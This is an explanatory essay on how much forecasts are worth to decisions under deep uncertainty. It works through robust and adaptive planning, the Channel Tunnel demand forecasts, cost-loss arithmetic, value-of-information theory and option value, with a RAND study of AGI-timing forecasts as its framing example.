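# The value of forecasting under deep uncertainty: avoiding surprise and knowing when to revisit a decision

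## The argument and the terms it uses

Forecasting means estimating what will happen, or how likely it is, before it happens. Governments and companies pay for forecasts because many of their choices take years to play out. For example, a city sizes its reservoirs for future rain, and a railway borrows against future fares. A point forecast gives a single value or date, while a probabilistic forecast gives the chances of different outcomes. People usually judge both by their accuracy, a score of how closely they match what happens. Forecast value is how much better a decision turns out, on average, with the forecast than without it. An accurate forecast can have little value, as when someone receives an exact earthquake warning but has no way out of the building.

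In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review predictions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. By AGI they mean AI systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They rate specific arrival dates among the least reliable signals in the field, and they advise policymakers to build the capacity to adapt instead of betting on a date. Given that advice, they ask themselves an awkward question: "what is the marginal value of better forecasting?"

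They argue that forecasting serves the adaptive strategy. Its main purpose, in their view, is "to reduce the risk of surprise", to show when a policy that assumes a particular date should be revisited, and to distinguish investments that work well in many futures from those that succeed in only one. Naming the right date matters less. Whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, a government benefits from having staff who can evaluate AI systems. A wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense only if change comes slowly, so a government that adopts one needs someone to track the pace. None of this reasoning is specific to AI, and planners of water supplies, airports and armies had already worked out most of it.

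### What makes uncertainty deep

Deep uncertainty exists when experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) gives this definition and takes the phrase from a 2001 talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in 1921 between risk, which people can calculate, and uncertainty, which they cannot. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014), a World Bank working paper, classes the chance of a car crash as risk, because insurers have ample records of crashes, and long-term land use and global economic growth as uncertainty.

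*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), the standard textbook, sorts uncertainty into increasing levels. At one level, people can estimate the odds, as when choosing a supermarket queue. At the next, they can identify a few plausible futures but not their odds, as when keeping an umbrella in the car. Uncertainty becomes deep when there are a great many plausible futures, or when people know only that they do not know.

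Any one of the three disagreements is enough to make uncertainty deep, but forecasting cannot resolve all three. Two ministers may accept the same probability of a flood and still disagree about what to do because one cares most about farmland and the other about wetlands, and no forecast, however accurate, would settle that disagreement.

### Predict first, or test first

The familiar way to plan is to settle on the most likely future, or on a set of probabilities, and then choose the action that does best under it. Marchau and colleagues call this "predict-then-act". Kalra and colleagues object that it requires people to agree on assumptions before they have looked at the options, which leads to gridlock when they disagree and brittle decisions when they agree. They propose first testing each option under a wide range of conditions to find out where it fails, and only then trying to agree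 on what to do. Marchau and colleagues also propose monitoring conditions after the decision and adjusting it as knowledge improves.

Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, gives an example from the reservoirs that supply Boston. The analysts began with the reservoirs and a target of a 95 per cent chance of fully meeting demand in any given year, whereas a conventional study would begin by predicting the region's climate in as much detail as possible. They modelled reliability as a function of average rainfall and temperature, then worked backwards to find the climates in which the existing system would miss the target. This splits all possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough". Climate scientists then need only judge how likely the "too dry" group is, which is easier than predicting the whole climate. The drawback is that a system that runs short one year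 in ten counts as a failure just as much as one that runs short in most years.

A scenario is a worked-out possible future for testing plans, usually without a probability. Analysts can write scenarios by hand or search for them. In a study of southern California's water that Helgeson describes, analysts tested 24 strategies against 500 sampled combinations of 16 uncertain inputs. For each combination, they checked whether the base plan's regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best strategy for that future, exceeded a set cost. An algorithm then looked for clusters among the failures and produced two scenarios, one in which the region had overbuilt and one in which it had underbuilt. Only three of the 16 inputs define these scenarios. Together they account for 75 per cent of the base plan's failures, so planners who relied on them alone would miss the other quarter.

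A robust choice is an option that does acceptably across many possible futures, even if it is the best in none of them. For example, someone building a dike can regret making it too low or too high. A modest dike with foundations broad enough to carry a taller one later may avoid disaster in every future without being the cheapest option in any.

That dike is also the beginning of an adaptive plan, in which planners take some steps now and decide in advance what would lead to further ones. A signpost is an indicator they watch to see whether the plan's assumptions still hold, and a trigger is the value of that indicator at which they reopen the decision or take the next step. Helgeson's example is Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport. Its managers might start work on a new runway, pay for noise insulation immediately because the noise is certain, and try to attract other airlines in case KLM moves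 its hub to Paris. Emissions from planes using the airport would be a signpost, and a rise of more than 10 per cent would trigger higher landing fees for the dirtier planes.

### The Channel Tunnel forecasts

Marchau and colleagues use the rail tunnel between England and France as a warning about the predict-first approach. The figures are in the *Review of HS1 Demand Forecasts* (2012), which HS2 Limited, the company planning Britain's second high-speed line, commissioned to learn from the first. At least a dozen forecasts from the decade before construction put Eurostar, the passenger train through the tunnel, at 11 to 17 million passengers in its first year and 21 to 27 million by 2010. It carried 2.9 million in 1995, its first full year, and 9.5 million in 2010. Getlink, the tunnel's operator, counted a record 11,814,753 in 2025, near the bottom of the range forecast for the first year.

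The forecasters had expected many ferry passengers to switch to the train, but the ferries cut their fares. Low-cost airlines then offered cheap flights to Prague or Spain, and the market between Britain and its nearest neighbours, which had grown strongly for years, stopped growing. Other predictions were about right. For example, Eurostar quickly took over 70 per cent of the air traffic between London and Paris.

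Later forecasts could start from actual passenger numbers and were more accurate. For 2010, a 1997–98 model predicted 13.8 million passengers, a 2000 model 11.0 million and a 2004–05 model 9.3 million. The last came out right because it overestimated market growth but its other assumptions were too cautious, so accuracy in one year is weak evidence that a forecaster understands the system.

By the end of 1997, Eurostar's revenue was so far below forecast that the consortium building the line from London to the tunnel gave up its plan for private finance, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress on the Channel Tunnel Rail Link*. In *The Channel Tunnel*, Anguera (2006) examined the whole tunnel, including freight, and found that forecasters had predicted its market share correctly but badly misjudged the size of the market. Construction costs also doubled. Anguera concludes that the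 British economy would have been better off without the tunnel.

That verdict makes the tunnel a less tidy example than the textbook suggests. Stress tests might well have exposed the danger of a price war. But nobody can dig half a tunnel and see how it goes, and signposts after opening day could only help with refinancing. If a better estimate of the market had stopped the project, accuracy would have been worth billions. HS2 Limited's review has it that nobody could easily have foreseen the stagnation, in which case testing was the only defence on offer. (The consultancy behind the later models, Booz & Company, appears to have had a hand in the review, which may colour that judgement.)

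### Kinds of surprise

For planning, a surprise is best defined as an event that breaks an assumption behind a decision and for which no response is ready, which is narrower than the everyday sense of any unexpected event. Participants in the Aspen Global Change Institute's workshop *Anticipating Global Change Surprises* drew up categories of unexpected events. Senator Bill Bradley's question to a panel of atmospheric scientists shows how difficult this is: "just what kind of surprises did you have in mind?" Three kinds of surprise matter here, and they call for different remedies.

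Forecasters may have listed an event but given it too low a probability. Kalra and colleagues describe a yearly survey in which American economists give a range that should contain the next year's economic growth nine times out of ten. Between 1993 and 2010, growth fell outside the range in six of 18 years, about three times as often as it should have. Better forecasting directly helps with this error, since forecasters who check their past ranges against the results can learn to widen them.

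Forecasters may also fail to list the event at all. Nearly all projections of American energy use to the year 2000 were far too high because they extended a century-old link between economic output and energy use, and didn't allow for the energy saving that the 1973 oil shock set off. The extreme case is what the writer Nassim Taleb calls a "black swan", an event that nothing in the past points to, that has enormous effects, and that people can explain only afterwards. Scoring rules reward forecasters only for questions that someone has asked. Scenario work may add events to the list, and general flexibility helps whatever the event turns out to be.

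In the remaining case, there was a forecast but no preparation. Sarma and colleagues point out that stronger unemployment insurance and retraining schemes take years of legislation and administration to set up. A government could receive an accurate warning of mass job losses and still have nothing in place when they came. In such a case, the response time (how long the protective step takes) exceeds the lead time (how far ahead the forecast comes), and a more precise forecast with the same lead time would not help.

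### Where the argument came from

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, all then at RAND, set out the core of the argument in a 2002 article, "Confronting Surprise". They argue that conventional analysis can leave planners more exposed to surprise because it focuses them on a single best forecast. Their 2003 book addresses the harder case of decisions with consequences 25 to 100 years away. In it, they propose asking which actions today fit people's long-term interests instead of what the long-term future will bring. Sarma and colleagues make nearly the same substitution 23 years later, replacing "when will AGI arrive?" with a question about preparing for a range of futures.

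The book tries the method on global sustainable development. The researchers used a simulation to generate many possible futures, each a century long, and tested candidate policies in them under four different ways of valuing the results. No fixed policy did well across all of these tests. The most promising policy set ten-year milestones for environmental performance and made adjustments every year to reach them, within a limit on cost. A group of RAND experts, standing in for the public, then imagined sharp breaks with current trends, and the team tested the policy against those too. Lempert and colleagues present this as a demonstration of method and make no policy recommendations. The demonstration's weak point is the last test, which included only surprises that a group of experts could think of.

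*Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) applies the idea to defence planning and is more pessimistic. Richard Danzig, then chairman of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, begins with the armoured vehicles that American engineers designed to fight the Soviet Union and the army used in Iraq and Afghanistan. There, the Abrams tank burned more fuel than the local infrastructure could deliver, and roadside bombs exposed weak points in the armour. Danzig distinguishes prediction, which identifies a particular course of events, from foresight, which identifies the variables that matter and a range of alternatives. He favours both but expects both to fail repeatedly. He therefore proposes deciding faster, postponing decisions that can wait, buying equipment that adapts easily or that nobody expects to last, and maintaining several competing designs.

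These writers know one another's work. Danzig thanks Lempert and Popper for comments, and Sarma and colleagues thank Danzig.

### Three claims and a rival view

The argument contains three claims, and evidence could support one and sink another.

1. Beyond some point, extra accuracy adds little to decisions.
2. Forecasts are worth most when they tell people that a decision needs another look.
3. Forecasting and scenario work reduce surprise.

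Sarma and colleagues rely on the claim about accuracy when they say that for policymakers AGI in 2027 rather than 2030 is "a distinction of limited operational consequence". That is right if the same preparations suit both dates. But it is hard to reconcile with their own point about unemployment insurance, where three years could determine whether a scheme exists. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for what a decision-maker gains by learning something before choosing, and it is zero unless the information could change the choice. The value of distinguishing 2027 from 2030 therefore depends on what other options policymakers have.

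The RAND study recommends setting explicit triggers for revisiting decisions, with concrete indicators attached, but it also warns against treating indicators as "trip wires". AI systems have already passed milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single one of them changed policy dramatically. Even a trigger based on a good forecast has no value if nobody acts on it.

The strongest doubt about avoiding surprise comes from inside the tradition. Danzig's fifth proposition is that planning across a range of scenarios is good practice but "will not prevent predictive ...". Lempert and colleagues are more hopeful, writing that a large enough set of scenarios will ideally contain one close to whatever happens.

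The rival view is that precision and long-range accuracy are worth pursuing. This view is persuasive when a choice is expensive to undo, as with the tunnel, or when the response takes longer to build than the warning signs take to appear. Adaptability also costs money. Danzig accepts that his competing designs would sacrifice some efficiency, and a planner with a trustworthy forecast could skip the duplication. Marchau and colleagues acknowledge that the newer methods are worth using only when uncertainty is deep and there are many options, and that they offer little advantage over ordinary prediction when the odds are well known.

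Another objection to doing without probabilities is that when experts decline to give them, people who know less supply their own. Marchau and colleagues report that some scientists make this argument in the climate debate. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, an article about the estimates that spy agencies write for governments, argues for assessing uncertainty openly because trying to eliminate it can make an estimate less accurate and less clear.

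## Theory: what a forecast is worth to a single decision

The simplest way to see whether extra accuracy matters is to consider a person who makes one choice, with or without a forecast, and cannot change it afterwards. In 1966 Ronald Howard, an American engineer and one of the founders of decision analysis, showed how to value information in this setting. The value of information is the average payoff from seeing the forecast and then choosing, minus the average payoff of the best choice without it.

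$$V = \sum_s P(s)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid s]\;-\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

In this formula, s is a signal (a possible forecast), P(s) is its probability, a is an action, and u(a) is the action's payoff, which depends on what happens. The first term is the average payoff from taking the best action for each signal. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) applies the formula to medical research, where the signal is the result of a trial, and subtracts its cost to find out whether the trial is worth running.

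### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists use a version of this problem that is simple enough to solve by hand. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, traces it to work from 1952 and 1977. A user must decide whether to pay for protection against bad weather. If the bad weather comes, a protected user loses only the cost of protection, while an unprotected user bears the whole loss.

Suppose a builder pours one concrete slab a day, and heavy rain falls on 5% of days. Covering a slab costs 10, and heavy rain ruins an uncovered slab, a loss of 100. Always covering costs 10 a day and never covering costs 5 a day on average, so a builder with no forecast should never cover. In general, covering pays when the chance of rain exceeds the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of protection divided by the loss, or 10% here.

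Suppose the builder now gets a yes-or-no forecast that raises an alarm before 80% of the days of heavy rain and 10% of the dry ones. Over 1,000 days, there are alarms for 40 of the 50 wet days and 95 of the 950 dry days. Covering the slab on all 135 alarm days costs 1,350, and the ten slabs ruined on wet days without an alarm cost 1,000, for an average of 2.35 a day. With a perfect forecast, the builder would cover the slab only on the 50 wet days and spend 0.5 a day. The imperfect forecast therefore saves 2.65 a day out of a possible 4.5, or about 59%.

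*MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents a system for forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, has the general formula. C is the cost of protection and L the loss:

$$\text{average expense} = \frac{(\text{hits}+\text{false alarms})\times C+\text{misses}\times L}{\text{number of cases}}$$

Meteorologists call the 59% the forecast's relative economic value. According to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), this value cannot exceed 1, and a user for whom it falls below 0 should go back to the best strategy based on the long-run frequency of the weather.

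### Why information can be worthless but not harmful

The builder's costs look like this when each day's average is split by signal:

| | Alarm (13.5% of days) | No alarm (86.5% of days) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the slab | 1.35 | 8.65 | 10 |
| Leave it uncovered | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5 |

Without the forecast, the builder must pick one row and pay its total. With the forecast, the builder can pick the cheapest entry in each column, for a total of 1.35 + 1.00 = 2.35. This can never cost more than keeping to one row, because the builder could still pick the same row in every column. The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof along these lines in 1967. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, credit earlier versions to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and others.

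Suppose instead that the site is awkward and covering costs 50. The top row becomes 6.75 and 43.25, and the bottom row stays the same, so leaving the slab uncovered is now cheaper in both columns. The forecast is worth nothing because the cheaper choice is the same whether or not there is an alarm. Covering the slab after every alarm would cost the builder 7.75 a day, against 5 for never covering it. An alarm still raises the chance of rain from 5% to about 30%, but covering at this price is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%. The forecast helps only builders whose cost-loss ratio lies between about 1% and 30%, which are the chances of rain after no alarm and after an alarm.

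Good's guarantee holds only on average, so a builder who covers a slab because of a false alarm still wastes 10 that day. It also requires the builder's probabilities to be right. If false alarms came on half of all dry days but the builder believed the figure was 10%, following the forecast would cost 6.15 a day, and the builder would be better off without the free forecast.

The information must also be free, in the sense that learning it doesn't change the payoffs. In Bradley and Steele's example, someone is choosing between reading *Murder on the Orient Express* and going for a walk. Learning the murderer's name beforehand costs no money but spoils the book. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that the choice must not affect the probabilities of the relevant events. Covering a slab doesn't affect the rain, but an opponent in a contest may respond to what a player does,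 and in that case extra information can leave the player worse off.

### Quality and value

In *What Is a Good Forecast?* (1993), the American meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished a forecast's accuracy, which he called its quality, from its value. He also listed consistency, which Brooks and Doswell (1996) summarise as how well a forecast matches the forecaster's own best judgement. He noted that value does not rise in proportion to quality, and may even fall as quality rises if quality is treated as a single quantity.

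The builder's forecast, which is right on 895 days out of 1,000, shows how this can happen. A forecaster who never gives an alarm is right on 950 days but is worth nothing. A third forecast, which gives alarms before only 40% of wet days and 1% of dry ones, is right on about 960 days, the most of the three. But the builder whose covers cost 10 would pay about 3.30 a day with it, against 2.35 with the original forecast. The builder whose covers cost 50 should prefer the third forecast, which cuts the daily cost from 5 to about 4.48, while the original is useless at that price.

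When one forecast is a noisy copy of another, the original is at least as valuable in every decision, whatever the user's costs and probabilities. The American statistician David Blackwell worked out this condition in 1951, and Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* illustrates it with two weather forecasts, one right 90% of the time and the other 80%. Anyone who has the better forecast can imitate the worse one by reversing it at random one time in eight. Nobody can turn the worse forecast into the better one by adding noise, because noise never adds information. Neither of the builders' two forecasts is a noisy copy of the other, which is why the builders rank them differently.

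Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, found similar reversals with real weather models. They used 2021 forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based system and from ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model, to simulate growers in Europe deciding whether to protect crops from frost. The two systems had about the same overall accuracy for temperature. At 15 days ahead, though, costs with the machine-learning model were up to 15% lower than with the physics-based system for growers of hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, and up to 11% higher for growers of crops that mild cold damages.

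The differences were small when Raeth and Ludwig simulated wind farms promising power to the grid. They suspect this is because a wind farm's choice, like a general accuracy score, depends on the whole range of possible wind speeds, whereas the frost decision depends on a few degrees. The study is limited because Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost figures and had to invent them, and because they checked each model against a different record of the actual weather. Even so, a general score is a poor guide for a user whose decision depends on one narrow part of the range.

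### How much accuracy is enough

The value of extra accuracy is limited, because no forecast can save the first builder more than 4.5 a day. The original forecast still falls 1.85 a day short of that limit, and each percentage point cut from its false alarm rate saves the builder another 0.095 a day.

By contrast, the builder with the awkward site gains nothing from halving false alarms from 10% of dry days to 5%, because following the forecast would still cost 5.38 a day. The forecast starts to save money when false alarms fall below about 4% of dry days, and at 2% it saves 1.05 a day. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) has a similar result for insurance, where a small piece of information about a risk is worthless to someone who thinks the risk too low to insure against. A large improvement in forecasts may therefore be useful to someone who gains nothing from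 a modest one.

A probability forecast can help more people than a yes-or-no forecast because each user can act at their own threshold, rather than one set for everybody. Forecasters usually estimate the probability by running a weather model many times with slight variations, called an ensemble, and counting the share of runs in which the event occurs. *MW-Nowcast* does this, then tries every threshold for each cost-loss ratio and reports the best result.

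In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single forecast of unusually warm weather one day ahead had value only for users with cost-loss ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.71. The low end matters most, because according to *GenCast* the ratios in severe weather are more typically between 0.01 and 0.2. Users with such low ratios should act on a small chance, because protection costs little compared with what they could lose.

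### When nobody agrees on the odds

The calculations so far assume that heavy rain falls on 5% of days. Suppose the builder moves to a new region, where one expert puts the chance at 1%, another at 15%, and others in between. If the chance is p, never covering costs 100p a day on average, and always covering costs 10. With the forecast, a wet day costs 28 on average, because the builder pays 10 for the cover 80% of the time and loses 100 the other 20%. A dry day costs 1 on average, so following the forecast costs 1 + 27p a day.

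| | Cost if p = 1% | Cost if p = 5% | Cost if p = 15% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cover | 1 | 5 | 15 | 9.95 |
| Always cover | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Follow the forecast | 1.27 | 2.35 | 5.05 | 0.27 |

The regret column shows how much more each option costs than the cheapest of the three for the same p. Never covering has its largest regret at 15%, where it costs 15 and following the forecast costs 5.05. Always covering has its largest regret at 1%, where it costs 10 and never covering costs 1. Following the forecast is cheapest for every p in the range above about 1.4%. Below that, never covering is cheaper, but by at most 0.27 a day.

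Following an imperfect forecast is therefore the robust choice. Without it, the two experts would give opposite advice, because covering is worthwhile only if rain falls on more than 10% of days, and one expert says 15% while the other says 1%. With the forecast, the first favours following it and the second objects only mildly, so their disagreement about the climate barely affects the decision.

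This result depends on the price of covers. If covers cost 50, following the forecast has a largest regret of 4.55, compared with 1.75 for never covering, so the builder with the awkward site should ignore the forecast even without knowing the odds.

The forecast's value depends on what a person believes p to be. On the original site, it is worth nothing to the expert who puts p at 1% and 4.95 a day to the expert who puts it at 15%. It is worth most, 6.3 a day, to someone who puts p at 10%. Without a forecast, that person would find covering and not covering equally good, and information tends to be most valuable to people who are undecided.

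Iskandar finds the same pattern in a model of chemotherapy that compares standard care with a drug meant to keep side effects from putting patients in hospital. The evidence supports 12 sets of assumptions, which lead to different conclusions about which treatment is better. Perfect information is worth about £329 per patient under one reference set. Across all mixtures of the 12, it is worth anywhere from £84 to £514, and it is worth the most under a mixture where the two treatments tie. If a health service funds research only when perfect information would be worth at least £250 per patient, an analyst who reported just the reference figure would recommend the research with more confidence than the evidence justifies.

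The builder's robust choice also assumes that the builder knows the hit and false alarm rates and that these stay the same whatever p turns out to be. With rain on 5% of days and hits at 80%, following the forecast is no longer worthwhile once false alarms come on more than 38% of dry days. The false alarm rate is comfortably below that limit, but the builder needs a track record to know this. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR warns that a forecast's actual value may fall short of its potential value if conditions change over time or if the record used to choose the threshold is too short. A forecaster of something that has never happened has no record. Even a model that has forecast well can mislead people about the effects of their own actions.

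The arithmetic also assumes that covers always work and that there is time to put them on. According to *Predictability past predictability present*, a paper on weather forecasting, a forecast's value depends on both the information it contains and people's ability to act on it.

### Can free evidence be bad?

Good's proof applies to someone with a single probability for each event. Bradley and Steele ask whether the guarantee still holds when a person has only a range of probabilities. In their example, two urns contain ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bettor can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

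However the marbles are divided between the urns, the chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1 on average. Before betting, the bettor can learn for free which urn the coin selected. If it is urn X, which may hold ten black marbles or none, the chance of black is now anywhere from 0 to 1, and the bet is worth anything from −1 to 3. The same is true if it is urn Y. Statisticians call it dilation when a precise probability becomes vague whatever the evidence turns out to be.

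A cautious person may judge each option by its worst expected result, a rule known as gamma-maximin. Such a person takes the bet if uninformed, with an expected payoff of 1, but refuses it once informed, with an expected payoff of 0. They would therefore pay any amount less than 1 in advance to avoid the information.

Another case, from Grünwald and Halpern's *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014), transfers easily to the building site. The builder knows that rain falls on 5% of days and never covers the slab. A stranger then offers a free daily rain alarm without explaining how it works. Whether or not the alarm sounds, the chance of rain could be anything as far as the builder knows. Under gamma-maximin, the builder then covers the slab every day, which costs 10 instead of 5.

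The forecast in the earlier example causes no such trouble, even when p could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. After an alarm, the range for the chance of rain widens to between 7% and 59%, and after no alarm it narrows to between 0.2% and 3.8%. A cautious builder therefore follows the forecast, covering after an alarm and not otherwise. In both the urn case and the stranger's alarm, the person doesn't know how the signal relates to the event. Vague odds matter much less when the forecast has a known record.

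Bradley and Steele describe the puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true: that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, that having imprecise probabilities is not irrational, and that every plausible decision rule for people with imprecise probabilities sometimes allows them to pay to avoid free evidence. They keep the last two claims and weaken the first to require only that a good rule never make avoiding the evidence the only acceptable choice.

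Bradley and Steele favour a rule that rejects an option only if some other option is better according to every probability in the range. They picture the range as a committee, in which Mrs Black is sure that urn X holds all the black marbles and Mr White is sure that it holds all the white ones. Each would want to learn which urn it is if they alone could place the bet afterwards, but each knows that the committee will be split by then and could act either way. Mrs Black's estimate of the value of learning therefore runs from −0.5 to 1.5, while not learning is worth 1 to her, less whatever the committee pays for it. Neither option is clearly better, so the rule permits the committee to learn and also permits it to pay not to. Bradley and Steele prove that learning is always acceptable under this rule. They argue that no plausible rule can do better, because rules that rank every option, such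 as gamma-maximin, will sometimes require people to pay to avoid learning.

That is a modest comfort, since the rule still lets a committee pay to avoid information. Iskandar gives a stronger guarantee under an extra condition. If people judge whole plans by their worst expected result before the signal arrives, and can plan to ignore the signal, free information never has negative value. The bettor could plan to bet regardless of which urn the coin selects, and that plan is worth exactly 1 however the marbles are divided. The builder could likewise plan to ignore the stranger. Iskandar notes that in research funding nobody has to act on an inconclusive trial.

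But the bettor may no longer want to carry out the plan after learning that it is urn X. Ye therefore restricts the principle to people who are sure they will stick to the plan that looked best beforehand. For them, more informative evidence is never worse, even if they have imprecise probabilities or an unusual attitude to risk. A commitment device can help, for example by carrying out the plan automatically with no chance to change it.

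Ye takes no side on whether rational people should keep to such plans. Critics say this sometimes means acting against one's current preferences. Defenders reply that there is something inconsistent about judging "if this happens, do that" to be the best plan and then not following the plan when the event occurs.

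## Theory: what a forecast is worth when the decision can be changed later

The builder can't change each day's decision once rain has ruined an uncovered slab. People who plan reservoirs or pensions work over decades, and they keep getting newer forecasts while they can still change their plans. How much this reduces the need for accurate long-range forecasts depends on how much it costs to change a plan and how long that takes.

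### Steps that nobody can undo

Economists started with the extreme case of a decision that cannot be reversed. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied choices such as whether to build on wild land. They concluded that someone who expects to learn more later should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step now. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value, or quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as "the value of information gained by delaying a decision" to do something irreversible. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

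Suppose a town can drain a wetland for housing now, or leave it and decide again in ten years. Compared with leaving the land wet, draining brings in 20 million in the first decade. In the second decade it brings in another 40 million if the wetland matters little for flood protection, and loses 60 million if it matters a lot. These outcomes are equally likely, so the second decade loses 10 million on average. Draining now is therefore worth 10 million on average, ignoring interest, and a town that compared it only with never draining would go ahead.

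Now suppose hydrologists will know the answer in ten years. If the town waits, it will drain the wetland only if the news is good, which gives it an even chance of 40 million, or 20 million on average, so waiting is the better choice. The option value of waiting is the full 20 million, because without the hydrologists the town would never drain in the second decade and waiting would be worth nothing. But the hydrologists' answer is worth only 10 million to the town, which could have made the other 10 million by draining at once. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the two quantities are distinct and that some of the conclusions change if the town can drain part of the land.

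Whether the town should wait depends on how accurate the forecast will be, even though it does not exist yet. If the hydrologists will be right with probability q, waiting is worth 50q − 30 million. At 90% that is 15 million, and the town should wait. At 75% it is 7.5 million, and the town should drain now. The break-even point is 80%.

The cost of reversing a decision matters too. If the town could restore the wetland for 10 million, it could drain it now, restore it if the news was bad, and make 35 million on average. This plan beats waiting as long as restoration costs less than 40 million. A company deciding whether to build a factory with no resale value has a similar problem, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses the connection between the theories of conservation and business investment.

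### A model of repeated adjustment

Most decisions fall between freely reversible and irreversible, and planners revise many of them repeatedly. Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen modeled such decisions in a working paper, *Valuing predictability* (2017), which they revised and published as the journal article *Prediction* (2021).

In each period a decision-maker sets some level X, such as a factory's output. There is a best level θ for that period, which keeps changing and which the decision-maker learns only after choosing. The loss in each period is

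$$\tfrac12\,(X_{\text{new}}-\theta)^2+\tfrac12\,\alpha\,(X_{\text{new}}-X_{\text{old}})^2$$

The first part is the cost of missing the best level, and the second is the cost of moving, which rises with α and with the square of the distance. A rapid change therefore costs more than a gradual one. With α = 1, moving ten units at once costs 50, while moving two units in each of five periods costs 10. Early warning saves money by allowing gradual change. Losses are multiplied by a discount factor β for each period of delay, so later losses count for less.

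In each period, the decision-maker receives a new forecast for every future period. Millner and Heyen measure accuracy as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the forecast's error. Precision depends on the lead time, and this profile of precision across lead times stays the same over time. An event ten periods away will be forecast ten times before it happens. The model assumes that the errors of these forecasts are independent, so their precisions add up.

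The best choice is a weighted average of the old level and the current estimates of the best levels, where μ₀ is the estimate for this period, μ₁ for the next, and so on:

$$X_{\text{new}}=aX_{\text{old}}+\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}b_t\,\mu_t,\qquad b_t=\frac{a}{\alpha}(a\beta)^t$$

$$a=\frac{c-\sqrt{c^2-4\alpha^2\beta}}{2\alpha\beta},\qquad c=1+\alpha+\alpha\beta$$

The weights sum to 1. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.75, the decision-maker puts 34% of the weight on the old level, 46% on the estimate for the current period, 14% on the next period and 4% on the one after. With α = 4, the old level gets 63% and the same three estimates get 16%, 9% and 5%. An α of 4 is high. Millner and Heyen estimate that once α passes 3, even a decision-maker who knew every future θ exactly would follow less than a tenth of θ's variation.

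### What accuracy is worth at each lead time

Millner and Heyen then ask what a small gain in precision m steps ahead is worth, relative to the same gain one step ahead. They call this ratio R_m:

$$R_m=\beta^{\,m-1}\times\left(\frac1\phi\right)^{m-1}\times\frac{1-(a^2\beta)^m}{1-a^2\beta}$$

The first factor is discounting, which favours short lead times. The second favours long ones, because people usually know less about the distant future before they get a forecast and so have more to gain from it. If φ is 1, they start out equally uncertain about every period. The lower φ is, the faster their initial knowledge declines the further ahead they look.

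The last factor is the benefit of early warning. A forecast made m steps before an event improves every decision until the event. A decision taken k steps before the event gives the estimate a weight b_k, and an error in the estimate causes damage proportional to the square of that weight. Each additional step before the event multiplies this square by (aβ)². The fraction on the right is the discounted sum of the damage avoided over all m decisions. It grows with α, since people who find change harder start adjusting sooner.

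With a discount factor of 0.9 and φ = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Steps ahead | Free adjustment (α = 0) | α = 0.75 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

When adjustment costs are fairly low, forecast accuracy is most valuable one step ahead. Once α exceeds about 0.79, it is most valuable two or more steps ahead. But if β is below about 0.62, accuracy one step ahead remains the most valuable, however high adjustment costs are.

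Long-range forecasts can be worth more than the table seems to show, because a step can last years. Millner and Heyen match the length of a step to how often new forecasts come out, which is daily for weather and quarterly for inflation. A government that discounts at 3% a year has a β of 0.9 when its steps are about three and a half years long. A forecast two steps ahead is then for seven years ahead, and one ten steps ahead is for 35 years ahead. When α is 4, the ten-step forecast is still worth 61% as much as the one-step forecast.

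Fading knowledge reverses the pattern whenever φ is smaller than β. For example, if φ is 0.85 instead of 1 and α is 4, accuracy ten steps ahead is worth about 2.6 times as much as accuracy one step ahead, and the ratio keeps rising with distance.

### How later forecasts replace earlier ones

Millner and Heyen acknowledge that R_m has a built-in flaw. It applies only to small gains by someone who has few other forecasts, so it doesn't account for the better-placed forecasts that will soon compete with one made today.

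Suppose the initial estimate of an event has a precision of 1, and so a variance of 1. One early forecast with a precision of 1 halves the variance to 0.5. But if nine more such forecasts will arrive before the event, the variance will fall to 0.10 without the early one and to 0.09 with it. The early forecast then adds almost nothing to the final estimate, and its remaining benefit is that it allowed gradual adjustment in the meantime.

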